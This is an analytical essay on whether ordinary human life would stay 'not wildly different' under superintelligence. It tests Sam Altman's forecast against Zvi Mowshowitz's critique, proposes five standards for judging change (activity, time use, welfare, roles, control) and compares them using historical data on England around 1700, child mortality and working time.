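# Would ordinary human life survive superintelligence? Families, creativity, games, leisure and the meaning of "not wildly different"

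## Altman's claim and the objection to it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at practically every kind of mental work, including scientific research and running companies. It is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he accepted a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, though he added that many people define it very differently. He put the stronger idea in everyday terms in July 2025, when he told the comedian Theo Von that his son, then four months old, "will never ever be smarter than an AI". Harvey summarises that interview in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (2025).

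The transition is the period in which companies build such systems and the systems take over most productive work. OpenAI is already planning for something like this. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI published a twelve-page policy paper on managing the "transition to superintelligence", which included proposals for sharing the economic gains.

Debate about the transition to superintelligence tends to focus on jobs and catastrophe. A plainer question is whether people would still raise children, paint, play cards and go swimming, and whether someone from 2025 would recognise the result as the same sort of life. Altman answered briefly in June 2025.

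### What Altman wrote

Altman made the claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay he posted on his blog on 10 June. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that "the takeoff has started". As Fortune (2025) explained, "takeoff" in AI circles refers to the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and the essay's title seemed to place Altman among those who expect a fairly slow one. He forecast systems that find novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s.

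In the passage that drew the criticism, Altman wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different" and that people will go on loving their families, being creative, playing games and swimming in lakes. But he wrote in the next sentence that the decade is likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other ways that are still very important.

Altman hedged these statements to different degrees. He said flatly that people will go on loving their families, called the wild differences likely, and wrote that the 2030s "may" resemble the present in the most important ways. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined large changes, including a decade's worth of research done in a year or a month, robots that run the entire supply chain for making more robots, whole classes of jobs going away, and perhaps space colonisation and high-bandwidth links between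 brains and computers by about 2035.

Altman gave three reasons, in passing and at different points in the essay, to expect some things to stay the same. He wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", citing the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. He also wrote that many will choose to live "in much the same way", even if some decide to "plug in" to machines. Finally, he argued that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they are hard-wired to care about other people and what they think and do, and don't care very much about machines.

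These reasons are not equally good. Adaptation is weak support for the claim that life will stay the same, since people also adapt to things that have changed. A refugee who has adapted to a new country does not have her old life back. The remark about choice holds only if the old way of living remains open and affordable to those who want it, which depends on incomes and laws as much as on taste. The remark about caring is the strongest support. A mother who wants to see her own son's drawing does not mind that a machine could produce a better one, and the same may be true of much of what people do with and for each other. Altman presented this as a fact about human nature and gave no evidence for it.

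Four months earlier, Altman had made a more cautious version of the claim, which covered one year rather than the decade he covered in June. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that life would go on mostly the same "in the short run" and that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. They would still fall in love, create families, get into fights online and hike in nature, but the long-term changes to society and the economy would be huge.

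Later versions of the claim kept the longer horizon but changed the wording. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected day-to-day life to "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia, but acknowledged that the fundamental socioeconomic contract might have to change. A month later, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called superintelligence almost certain within ten years and said he expected that, "in some sense", daily life and the things people care most about would change very little.

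These are four different claims, about how people divide their time, which activities survive, how life feels, and what people value. Any of them could be true while the others were false. For example, someone could feel that life was much as usual while spending the day in a way that nobody did ten years before.

### The low bar

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied the same month in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). He agreed with Altman's sentence about families and lakes, so long as the reader notices the word "may". But he objected that it would take very little to make the sentence true, since people did all those things in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 10,000 BCE or 100,000 BCE. He wrote that Altman was "essentially asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive".

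The objection is that Altman's claim rules out too little to be informative. His list fits a band of foragers, a medieval village and a modern suburb equally well, so learning that it will also fit 2035 gives almost no clue to which of them 2035 will resemble, or whether it will resemble any of them. Judged by the same list, life did not become wildly different in the most important ways between stone tools and smartphones. Altman could accept that, and some people would. But then "not wildly different" allows for a change as large as any in human history, which makes the claim much less reassuring than it sounds.

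The list does rule out extinction, as well as a world in which people have stopped caring for each other or have turned into something else. Mowshowitz does not regard that as trivial. Later in the same piece he hopes that in a thousand years there will be people at all, "actually alive, doing things at all". For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a forecast of survival is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

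Even the modest part of Altman's 2025 claim depends on work he considers unfinished. The essay's suggested path begins with solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably towards what people collectively want over the long term. More than a year later he said "We have not solved alignment", and that he believed no lab had, according to Mint in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* (2026). On 30 November 2026 he went further and called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, so that people remain in control of the future, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

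Mowshowitz also criticized Altman's supporting remarks. He wrote that people can't adapt to some changes because, like decapitation, those changes kill them, and that no amount of adapting would let people compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He thought the industrial precedent was misleading because earlier technologies were tools that made humans more capable, whereas a superintelligent system would do both the old jobs and the new ones. He also asked whether Altman had any model of what such a world would look like.

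Yet he made one exception, writing that AI will do everything better "except insofar as the thing doesn't count unless a human does it". That is close to Altman's remark that people care about people. The two men agree more than their tone suggests on what would be left for humans to do, but they disagree about how much of a life it can fill and whether anything guarantees it.

### Altman as reassurance

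On a more charitable reading, which is probably the right one, Altman meant that much will change but that readers should not expect to lose what matters most to them. He wrote "in the most important ways", and he followed that sentence immediately with its opposite. The December 2025 version fits this reading well, since he said in one sentence that he expected the future "to feel weird" and that daily life would change very little.

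In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in June 2025, the economics writer James Pethokoukis read the essay in roughly this spirit, as a serious piece that was also meant to persuade and was timed to answer growing anxiety about AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had been warning of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively. Pethokoukis had some sympathy for the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a while to get from the laboratory to the market. He also noted that Altman is not a disinterested observer. Altman could still be right, but his reassurance needs support from other sources.

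If the passage is meant as reassurance, Mowshowitz's dates start to look like evidence for it. People loved their families through the coming of farming, through empires, plagues and factories, so the habit is evidently robust. But none of those upheavals introduced something that could do every kind of mental work better than people could. This record is decent evidence that family love would survive more upheavals like those, but weaker evidence that it would survive superintelligence.

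The kinder reading has another problem, which Altman himself illustrated a year later. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. Before electricity, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of the day at sunset. As access spread, Altman and Pachocki wrote, "ordinary life changed". Presumably those households loved their children, sang and played games before and after. By Altman's June 2025 list, then, electricity changed nothing that mattered most, but by the June 2026 account it changed ordinary life. Both descriptions are true, and they differ in how much detail they include. A reader who wants to know whether the 2030s will be "wildly different" needs to know which kind of description Altman is giving.

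### The singularity, early or late

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed the technological singularity, the idea Altman's title refers to, in a 1993 essay. According to Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Vinge argued that people would build computers at least as intelligent as humans, that those computers would rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and that the world would change so much that it became "utterly unrecognizable". By that definition, a singularity that leaves daily life much the same is close to a contradiction. Altman keeps the idea of self-improvement but drops, or at least softens, the claim that the world would become unrecognisable.

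In July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the older meaning of the term, since Altman describes the change as beginning while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. He expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", as Zahn (2026) also reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argued that his claim does not meet Vinge's definition, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so it cannot make itself smarter without another round of training that humans start. They also rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

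AI has become more capable since then. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), counted it among hundreds of long-open problems solved with AI since September. It is still unclear how far this ability extends beyond mathematics and coding, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In August, humans at the leading laboratories were still choosing the research goals and checking the results, and Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), warned that even very fast progress inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

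Most people's days look much as they did in 2024, but this is weak evidence for Altman's forecast. AI systems have not yet taken over most productive work, so the similarity is equally consistent with a large change that has not yet spread beyond the laboratory.

### Three questions in one sentence

Altman and his critics are partly addressing different questions, because his sentence combines three: whether the activities would continue, whether life would be similar, and whether it would be good.

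Altman's claim requires the least if it means only that people will go on loving, making things, playing and swimming in lakes. For that, they have to be alive, with some freedom, some company and a lake they can get to. If those conditions hold, the human record makes it very likely that Altman is right. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the conditions will hold.

A claim that life will be similar needs to specify whose life it is being compared with, in what year, and in what respect. Two people can both play games with their children yet differ in their working hours, their health, how much others need them, and how much say they have over what happens to them. Mowshowitz objected that the survival of such activities would show little, though he never denied that they might survive.

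How good life would be is a separate question from how closely it would resemble life today. The farmhouse that the power lines missed kept its old ways, including washing laundry in tubs, but few people would call it lucky. A world without disease would be very different from the present one and, in that respect at least, better. Altman's own hopes are mostly about how good life could be. In April 2026, he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today, and added that the outcome "is not guaranteed". Some of his worries are also about how good life would be. People in a fully automated world might still love their families and swim in lakes, but in June 2026 he and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be dangerous and also "unfulfilling".

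## Five standards for calling a life unchanged

"Not wildly different" is an incomplete comparison until someone specifies five things: whose life is meant, which other life it is compared with, which features count, how detailed the description is, and how large a difference would be wild. Someone who chooses these after the outcome is known can make almost any forecast seem correct.

It matters whose life is being judged, because averages hide differences between people. When Altman wrote that most of "us" had got used to living with digital intelligence, Mowshowitz asked who "us" was. He thought the claim was false for the people of Earth or the United States, and at best plausible for Altman's readers. The same question applies to Altman's prediction that people will still swim in lakes. A shareholder in an AI company and an unemployed translator may both be swimming in 2035, but the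 translator may be free to swim on a weekday because nobody wants his work.

The baseline is the life, at a stated place and time, with which another life is compared. Altman's essay uses two baselines but states only one. His sentence about families presumably compares the 2030s with the present, while the next sentence compares them with "any time that has come before". A way of life could be similar to life in California in 2025 but very different from life in a Bengali village in 1825.

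Counting the features two periods share can't show how alike they are unless someone first decides which features matter. The philosopher Quine (1969) pointed out that to count common properties, we must first settle what counts as a property, since any two things belong together in any number of sets. If we form every possible set from ten decades, for example, any two decades appear together in exactly 256 sets, so the count never makes one pair more alike than another.

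A complete claim might be that in 2036 a typical working adult in Manchester will divide the day among sleep, work, care and leisure as in 2025, give or take two hours. This claim is worth making because it could easily turn out to be false.

### Too coarse and too fine

The level of description, meaning how much detail a comparison keeps, causes more error than the other four choices because it is so easy to miss. All periods look the same if the comparison records only that people are born, eat, look for company and die. Every decade looks different if it includes enough detail, since hardly any parent in 1995 sent a photograph of a child's lunch to a grandmother abroad within the minute.

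Altman's examples are at the coarse end, and anthropologists have a good idea of what else belongs there. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) defined human universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, as far as anyone has examined the record. His examples include the family, kinship systems and play. Music and dance occur in all societies, though not every person makes music or dances. A longer version, reproduced as *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, also includes poetry, decorative art and music that people regard as a creation. So families, creativity and play (if not necessarily games with rules) are found in every society on record, while access to a lake depends on where one lives.

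The evidence for human universals has gaps, because nobody can study every society and, as Brown conceded, the sampling has mostly not been rigorous. In *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown (2017) looked back on his 1991 book and wrote that in a new edition he would reconsider having counted the Oedipus complex. He took up the subject partly because, as a typical relativist, he had bet a colleague that certain supposed universals would turn out not to be universal, and lost. He also thought that comparing even two societies could be highly suggestive if they were different enough. For example, in the 1930s, Australian prospectors filmed their meeting with New Guinea highlanders whom no outsider had reached before, and the two groups had a lot in common that neither could easily have borrowed from the other. Family, play and music are among the safer entries on the list of universals.

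A more serious complaint is that the items on such a list may mean too little to be useful. In *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, Geertz asked that universals be "substantial ones and not empty or near-empty categories", and argued that they can't be. To call religion universal, one has to define it loosely enough to cover both Aztec human sacrifice and Zuñi rain dances, which leaves the word with little content. He called such categories "fake universals", a term he took from a fellow anthropologist, A. L. Kroeber. In his best example, the Zuñi prize restraint and the Kwakiutl encourage exhibitionism, but a colleague had proposed that both honour a universal value by prizing the norms of their own culture. Geertz called this proposal an evasion.

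Brown answered that the human mind supplies a small number of goals, which people reach by a potentially infinite variety of means. If so, the underlying sameness is real even when customs look nothing alike. Geertz could accept much of this, since he agreed that it is neither false nor unimportant that people everywhere mate, have children and shelter from the rain. But he denied that such facts do much to describe anyone. His objection is the one that counts in judging a forecast, however deeply the love of family is rooted in human nature.

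Brown's examples of universals include the family and play, but also the division of labour, exchange, cooperation and toolmaking, which Altman did not mention. If machines took over all productive work, people might stop dividing labour among themselves in any serious way, which no known society has done. Superintelligence might then count as a real break even in a coarse description of human life.

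Brown also distinguished absolute universals from conditional ones, which appear wherever some condition holds. He compared the conditional kind to calluses, which not everyone has but which sustained friction on the hand produces. A trait found in every society so far may be conditional on something those societies all shared, such as people needing each other's work. Brown did not classify the family or play as conditional, and there is no particular reason to think he should have. But we can't tell from the record whether they are, because the condition has never been absent.

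### The activity standard

By the activity standard, a life is unchanged if people still do the same kinds of things. A family that moves from Leeds to Lyon still cooks, works, argues and plays football, so it meets the standard, and most people would agree that it lives much the same life in a new place. Altman's sentence fits this standard best.

This standard goes wrong when the same verb covers very different lives. A mother who loses three of her six children and a mother who sees both of hers grow up are both "raising children". Few people would consider the difference between their lives minor.

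The standard also depends on the choice of categories. In *The global human day*, Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) sorted all human activity into 24 categories, using data from more than 140 countries. One category includes playing computer games, practising an art, visiting relatives, watching television and doing nothing. Swimming would come under active recreation. Altman's four examples therefore fit into about two categories, and someone who gave up painting, chess and visits to cousins to watch television would count as having an unchanged life.

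Another weakness is that the standard doesn't account for how much people do an activity. Someone who used to paint every day and now paints once a year would still count as painting.

### The time standard

Counting hours resolves the case of the painter. Under this standard, a person's life is unchanged if they divide their hours among activities in similar proportions to before. Since everyone has 24 hours a day, any two people's lives can be compared on the same scale, whatever their incomes or beliefs.

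Fajzel and colleagues calculated how the average person spends the day, using data from the whole of humanity, children included, mostly for 2000 to 2019. Sleep and time in bed take 9.1 hours, and things that directly affect human bodies, minds and experiences, from washing and schooling to meals and games, take 9.4. Changing the physical world, which includes growing food, cooking, building and cleaning, takes 3.4 hours, and transport and organisation take 2.1. The time spent on some activities, such as providing food, depends heavily on national income, but time spent eating shows no consistent relationship to it.

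A standard statistic, the index of dissimilarity, turns two such days into a single number. Cox (1999), in *DISSIM*, a small program for calculating it, gives the formula

D = ½ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of the day that an activity takes up in the two lives, and the sum runs over all the activities. D is 0 when the days are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The reference entry *dissimilarity, index of* explains the number as the proportion that would have to move to make the two distributions the same. The halving is there because every hour that leaves one activity turns up in another, and the sum would otherwise count it twice.

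Here is an invented example, in which paid work disappears and care and leisure take its place.

| Activity | Hours before | Hours after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Work | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Care | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Leisure | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 18 |

Half of 18 is 9, so D = 9/24, or 0.375. Nine hours of the day have gone somewhere else.

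The invented change is more than three times as large as the change at retirement, and it would happen to people of working age. In *One day you'll wake up and won't have to go to work*, a study of time use and mental health, new retirees spent on average 125 fewer minutes a day working and 25 fewer on transport. The time went mainly to chores, screens and sleep. That makes D about 0.10.

A nurse who changes hospitals but keeps her hours has a D of zero, and "unchanged" seems fair. But D is also zero for two societies whose days match to the minute, even if parents in one of them bury half their children. More births make up for the deaths there, so parents spend the same number of hours on care, and funerals take no more of the day than weddings do in the other society. A parent from either society would find it grotesque to call the two lives the same.

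D also doesn't measure when in the day something happens, so it can be zero between a night-shift worker and a day-shift worker. When the shares are averages, it is also zero between a country where everyone works four hours a day and a country where half the people work eight and the rest have no job. Categories can also hide large changes. Fajzel and colleagues put paid daycare and parents' care of their own young children in one class, which suits their purpose of tracking what human time achieves. But if every parent in a town took a job looking after someone else's toddler, the town's childcare hours could stay the same.

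The problem of detail also affects D, which can change with the grouping of activities even when the two days being compared stay the same. Suppose that the three hours of leisure before the change were all television and the ten hours after it are all sport. If television and sport count as separate activities, D rises from 0.375 to 0.5. If leisure stays one activity but work and care are combined, D falls to 0.29. Stewart (2006), in *Assessing alternative dissimilarity indexes for comparing activity profiles*, tested four indexes of this kind and found that unweighted ones are sensitive to how finely activities are grouped, while weighted ones are robust. That helps a statistician choose between reasonable sets of categories, but it can't correct for an unreasonable set. If the only category is "being alive", everyone spends 24 hours on it and every index of difference is zero.

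### The welfare standard

We need a measure that includes death to account for the buried children. By the welfare standard, a life is unchanged if health, lifespan, safety and material comfort stay about the same. A great improvement therefore fails the standard, just as a disaster does.

These things are hard to combine in one number because years of life and plates of food have no common unit. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, solved this by imagining a person, named Rawls after the philosopher, who will be given a random life in some country, not knowing whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or whether he will die young. They then asked what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States as good to him as one in, say, France. That fraction, λ, is the consumption-equivalent measure of French welfare.

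In the simplest version of their model, the expected welfare of a whole life is

U = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²)

where e is life expectancy and the bracket is the welfare of one average year. Within the bracket, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of time away from paid work, σ² measures how unequally people consume, and ū is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. To find λ, one scales down American consumption until U is the same for both countries.

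France's λ was 92 percent, even though its consumption per person was only 60 percent of the American figure. The French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours per person a year compared with 877 for Americans, and had less inequality. Each of these advantages added roughly ten percentage points.

The formula also distinguishes between the two societies with identical days. If half of all children die at birth and everyone else lives to 80, life expectancy is 40. Expected lifetime welfare is therefore half that of the other society, even though the survivors eat the same food and follow the same daily schedule.

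The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In the poorest countries, the model puts a low value on a year of life. If we apply that value to the years people there lose, it makes little difference whether they live to 50 or to 80, which Jones and Klenow admitted "seems extreme". With the American value of a year, the same shortfall has a large effect. They reported the more cautious figures and gave the others as a check. Anyone who compares a very poor past with a rich present must also choose which period's value of a year to use.

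The welfare standard rightly counts a life as unchanged when an accountant becomes a teacher with the same pay, health and holidays. But it also counts a man's life as unchanged if he is put under permanent house arrest in his own comfortable home, as long as his doctor visits and his groceries are delivered, which seems plainly wrong.

Jones and Klenow were open about such omissions. They counted illness only through its effect on length of life, and they left out the direct benefits of the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. They also judged every country by one set of preferences. Their ℓ combines leisure with work done at home, so an hour spent bathing a baby has the same value as an hour of television. If work disappears, the formula can only show a gain for someone who loses a job and keeps the full income, because it counts time away from paid work as a benefit.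 Some people would be delighted with that change, but others would feel a loss that the formula leaves out.

### The role standard

They would have lost a role. By the role standard, a life is unchanged if people need one another, and their activities serve purposes, in the same ways as before. A village doctor who swaps her horse for a car meets this standard. Her days look different, but her patients would still suffer without her.

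Superintelligence threatens this standard by making people redundant, meaning that what they do is no longer needed because a machine would do it as well or better. This can happen without any change in the earlier measures. A man might cook dinner for his family every evening, at the same hour and with the same skill, before and after they get a machine that would cook it better. His family would once have gone hungry without him, but now he cooks because he likes to or because they like him to.

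Altman partly conceded that roles would change. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs" and are just playing games to entertain themselves. He hoped that jobs in the far future would look even more fake, and was sure they would feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. Mowshowitz doubted that the farmer would see today's jobs this way. He thought that once someone explained them, the farmer would sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer today would, and would regard the unnecessary ones as he regarded posts at his king's court. Mowshowitz is more convincing on this point. A tax accountant doesn't grow food, but people get into trouble if the accounts are wrong. People can also feel that a job matters when it doesn't, and the role standard depends only on whether it does.

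The role standard also gives bad results. If a servant passes from a kind master to a cruel one who needs the same work, her life is unchanged by this standard, even though it has been ruined. When a household gets piped water, it no longer needs its children to carry buckets. The standard counts that as a change, perhaps a large one for the children, but hardly anyone would mourn it. People seem to care about being needed for some things and by some people, and a usable version of the standard would have to specify which.

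### The control standard

The man under house arrest also lacked a say in the matter. Under the control standard, a life is unchanged if people have as much say as before over what happens to them. This covers private decisions, such as where to live and whom to marry, and a share in collective ones. A town that elects a new mayor under the old rules meets this standard, even if the result makes half the voters miserable.

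People can have many options without having a say in how things are run. Automated systems could offer every resident of a city a thousand dishes, free travel and any film ever made, while no resident or group of residents could change how the systems worked. People there would have more to choose from than anyone alive today, but less control than a member of a village council. Altman's plan for superintelligence includes giving users a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Mowshowitz asked how society would decide on those bounds once its most capable agents were AIs.

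As with roles, the standard can mislead in both directions. A serf who had no say under his lord would have none under a benevolent machine that ran the estate, so by this standard his life would be unchanged, even if the machine cured his illnesses and sent his children to university. And a patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up nearly all control for an afternoon without feeling that her life has changed. She can refuse beforehand and complain afterwards. Giving up control that one can take back differs from losing it for good, although the two may look identical at the time.

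### A test of informativeness

Because all five standards are adjustable, a forecaster can always find one that gives the answer he wants. A standard is useful only if some past change fails it and some possible future passes it, a test that rules out the worst choices. The first condition turns Mowshowitz's objection into a rule. Without the second, a standard would count life as changed whatever happened.

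The activity standard fails this test at Altman's level of description, because every known society has had families, play and art. It also fails when the description is very detailed. If life counts as unchanged only when people use the same apps and hum the same songs, then life in 2035 will count as changed with or without superintelligence, as life in 2015 did.

Standards between these extremes can rule out some past changes and still allow for some futures with superintelligence. Compulsory schooling changed how children spent their days by taking them out of the fields, and moving five hours gives a D of 0.21. D could stay well below that in a future where most adults keep their jobs, whether from need or from habit. Piped water fails the standard for roles, but a world that used superintelligence mainly for research could pass if people went on nursing, teaching and cooking for one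 another. The abolition of serfdom changed how much say people had. Under a future government, people could keep about as much say as they have now if voters were able to overrule the machines.

The welfare standard registers change almost too easily. Jones and Klenow found that their measure of welfare grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, and at 3 percent living standards double in 24 years. By a strict welfare standard, life would therefore have counted as changed within a generation, though few people who lived through that period would call it wildly different from what came before. Either the threshold for "wild" has to be much higher than a doubling, or welfare is not mainly what people mean by the word.

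A standard can pass the test and still be a poor one. Whether men wear hats outdoors would pass, since in many cities most men once did and later stopped, and fashion could stay as it is for another decade, but people don't much care about it. Altman's phrase was "in the most important ways", so a standard for judging his forecast also has to pick out something people would mind losing. The burial of half a society's children, the locked front door and the dinner that nobody needed are better places to look for that than swimming in lakes.

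## Pre-industrial and modern lives compared

The change from village life in England around 1700 to life in a rich country today is the largest change in ordinary life that historians can follow in any detail. The central part of it was the Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and handwork to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Hardly anyone disputes that the change was enormous, so it is a useful reference point for the five standards.

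England in 1700 is a generous baseline because it was already richer than most of the world, and much of its population worked outside farming. A comparison that began in a Russian or Bengali village would show a wider gap.

### What carried on

*Rhythms of Work* (Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues, 2025) opens its account of English working life with Margaret Johnson, a butcher's wife in Handley, Cheshire. Papers from a theft case record some of what she did in the autumn of 1662. She sold perry to her neighbours. Thomas Stockton, a sixteen-year-old servant, drank until his money ran out and later brought her apples to settle the debt. On Saturday 25 October she got up about two hours before dawn, drove the pigs away from the straw, saw that the horses were missing, and walked into the village to light a candle so that she and her husband could cut up meat for market. Around sunrise they set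 off for Chester, seven and a half miles away.

Most of this is easy to recognise. A couple run a small business, sell drink to the neighbours, let a teenager run up a debt and start early on their busiest day. Other witnesses in similar records dated events by festivals, fairs and christenings. According to historical demographers, English women first married at about 26, later than most people imagine. Printers sold cheap ballads for people to sing. In July 1697 a newspaper reported an eleven-a-side cricket match in Sussex with fifty guineas apiece at stake. Coroners held inquests on people who drowned while bathing in rivers, so people swam too.

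So everything on Altman's list was there, but the household looks less familiar when described in more detail. Thomas had stolen the apples from his master. Margaret feared her husband, so she had Thomas leave them in an outdoor shed an hour before midnight, and she carried them up to a loft while her husband was out looking for the horses. Under the common law, a wife's goods belonged to her husband, and for practically everyone only death ended a marriage. Thomas was living and working in someone else's household at sixteen, as many English adolescents did.

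### Deaths in childhood

Pre-industrial and modern lives differ most in child mortality. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected death rates for 20 hunter-gatherer populations and 43 historical ones. They estimated that about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and about 47.5 percent of children before puberty. That is roughly the rate among Old World monkeys, and higher than among orangutans or bonobos.

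These averages combine very different places and cover only populations with recorded figures. England did better than the average. Historians who linked each family's baptisms and burials in parish registers estimate that around a third of English children in this period died before fifteen.

*Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest United Nations estimates, for 2024. In high-income countries, 5.1 of every 1,000 children die before they turn five (uncertainty range 5.0 to 5.3). Worldwide, the figure is 37.4.

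In Volk and Atkinson's past populations, an average of 270 of every 1,000 infants died in their first year, more than fifty times as many as now die in their first five years in rich countries. Even in the country with the highest rate today, excluding very small countries, 115.6 of every 1,000 children die before age five, which is still below the past average for the first year. These comparisons understate the decline in child mortality because the past figure covers only one year of life and the modern figures cover five.

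Large families made parents even more likely to lose a child. If a couple had five children, each with a one-in-three chance of dying before fifteen, the chance that all five survived was (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent, so roughly seven couples in eight would lose at least one. This calculation assumes that the deaths were independent. In fact they clustered in certain households, so more than 13 percent of such couples would have lost none, but losing a child was still a normal part of being a parent. Parents of two children in a high-income country today have about a 1 percent chance of losing one before the age of five.

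Rich countries are not typical of the present either. Sharrow and colleagues found that 58 percent of the world's under-five deaths in 2024 occurred in sub-Saharan Africa, where the under-five mortality rate is 71.6 per 1,000.

### Length of life, births, income and schooling

The demographers E. A. Wrigley and R. S. Schofield reconstructed England's population from the registers of 404 parishes. They estimated that life expectancy at birth around 1700 was in the upper thirties, compared with more than 80 in most rich countries now. The average was low largely because many children died. Someone who reached thirty could expect to live to about sixty, so villages had grandparents, though fewer than today. Women had between four and five children on average, compared with fewer than two in nearly every rich country now.

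Estimates of the share of English workers in farming around 1700 run from just under 40 percent to about half, compared with about 1 percent of workers in Britain today. The earlier share is hard to estimate partly because people did more than one job. Whittle and colleagues found that 52 percent of people's work tasks in August were agricultural, as craftsmen left their trades to help with the harvest and commerce fell to its lowest point of the year.

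Real income per person has risen roughly fifteenfold since 1700, based on estimates for early England by Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians, joined to modern national accounts. The exact multiple shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on comparing the prices of things that existed in both periods, and antibiotics, for example, were not available at any price in 1700.

Another reason literacy is hard to measure is that few people left any evidence of it except a signature. The historian David Cressy counted how many people signed documents and how many made a mark instead, and estimated that about 45 percent of men and 25 percent of women could write their names in the 1710s. More could probably read, because schools taught reading before writing. Nearly all adults in rich countries can now read and write.

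### The villager's working year

We cannot safely assume that people in 1700 worked far more than people do now, or far less.

Most wage records are for day labourers, and they show daily pay but not the number of days worked. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, got round this by collecting the pay of workers hired by the year. They assume that workers could move between the two kinds of job, so neither could pay much better than the other for long. As an invented example, suppose a farm servant earns 2,400 pence a year, including the value of his board, and a day labourer nearby earns 10 pence a day. The labourer would have to work 240 days to earn as much, so 240 days is a reasonable guess at the length of the working year.

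In an earlier version of the work, Weisdorf and Humphries concluded that previous estimates had overstated the length of the medieval working year and understated it for the Industrial Revolution. If so, people in England worked more and more days a year over the centuries before factories. Economic historians call this an "industrious revolution", and one explanation is that people gave up holidays to buy new goods such as tea, sugar and clocks. *Unreal wages?* attributes the beginning of modern economic growth to this extra work and dates it more than two centuries earlier than usual.

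The method gives too few days if workers accepted lower pay in exchange for the security of a yearly contract. Judy Stephenson has used evidence from the building trades to argue that building workers in London worked as few as 180 days a year, where historians had usually assumed 250. A full-time British employee who takes the legal minimum of 28 days' leave works about 232 days, which is between the two estimates, so historians can't yet say whether a labourer in 1700 worked more days a year than a British employee does today.

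Wage records also leave out most of the work women did. The court records that Whittle and colleagues used include more of it, because a witness might mention milking or carrying water while explaining where she had been when a horse was stolen. They collected 9,650 such tasks from the two centuries before 1700. The records show that people knew the time and kept regular working days and weeks. This contradicts the historian E. P. Thompson's well-known account, in which labour was casual and irregular until factory owners disciplined it by the clock. If Whittle and colleagues are right, the villager's working day was closer in its regularity to the office worker's than Thompson's account suggests.

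### Foragers and leisure

Anthropologists have long disagreed about how much leisure hunter-gatherers (foragers) had. Most scholars assumed that foragers worked constantly just to survive until 1966, when Marshall Sahlins called them the "original affluent society". He argued that they could live on two to four hours' work a day, and that they had plenty of free time because, without markets, they weren't tempted to work for more goods.

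Critics replied that Sahlins had very little data and that work is hard to tell from play in a society without jobs. A man who mends his bow while gossiping with his brother could be counted as working or playing. Estimates of working hours also depend on whether cooking, fetching firewood and minding children count as work.

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, had better evidence. Between 1972 and 1987, researchers living in eight small societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia visited people at random times and recorded what each was doing, making 45,019 observations of 863 adults. Bhui and colleagues counted cooking, housework and childcare as work, along with hunting, farming and anything done for sale or wages.

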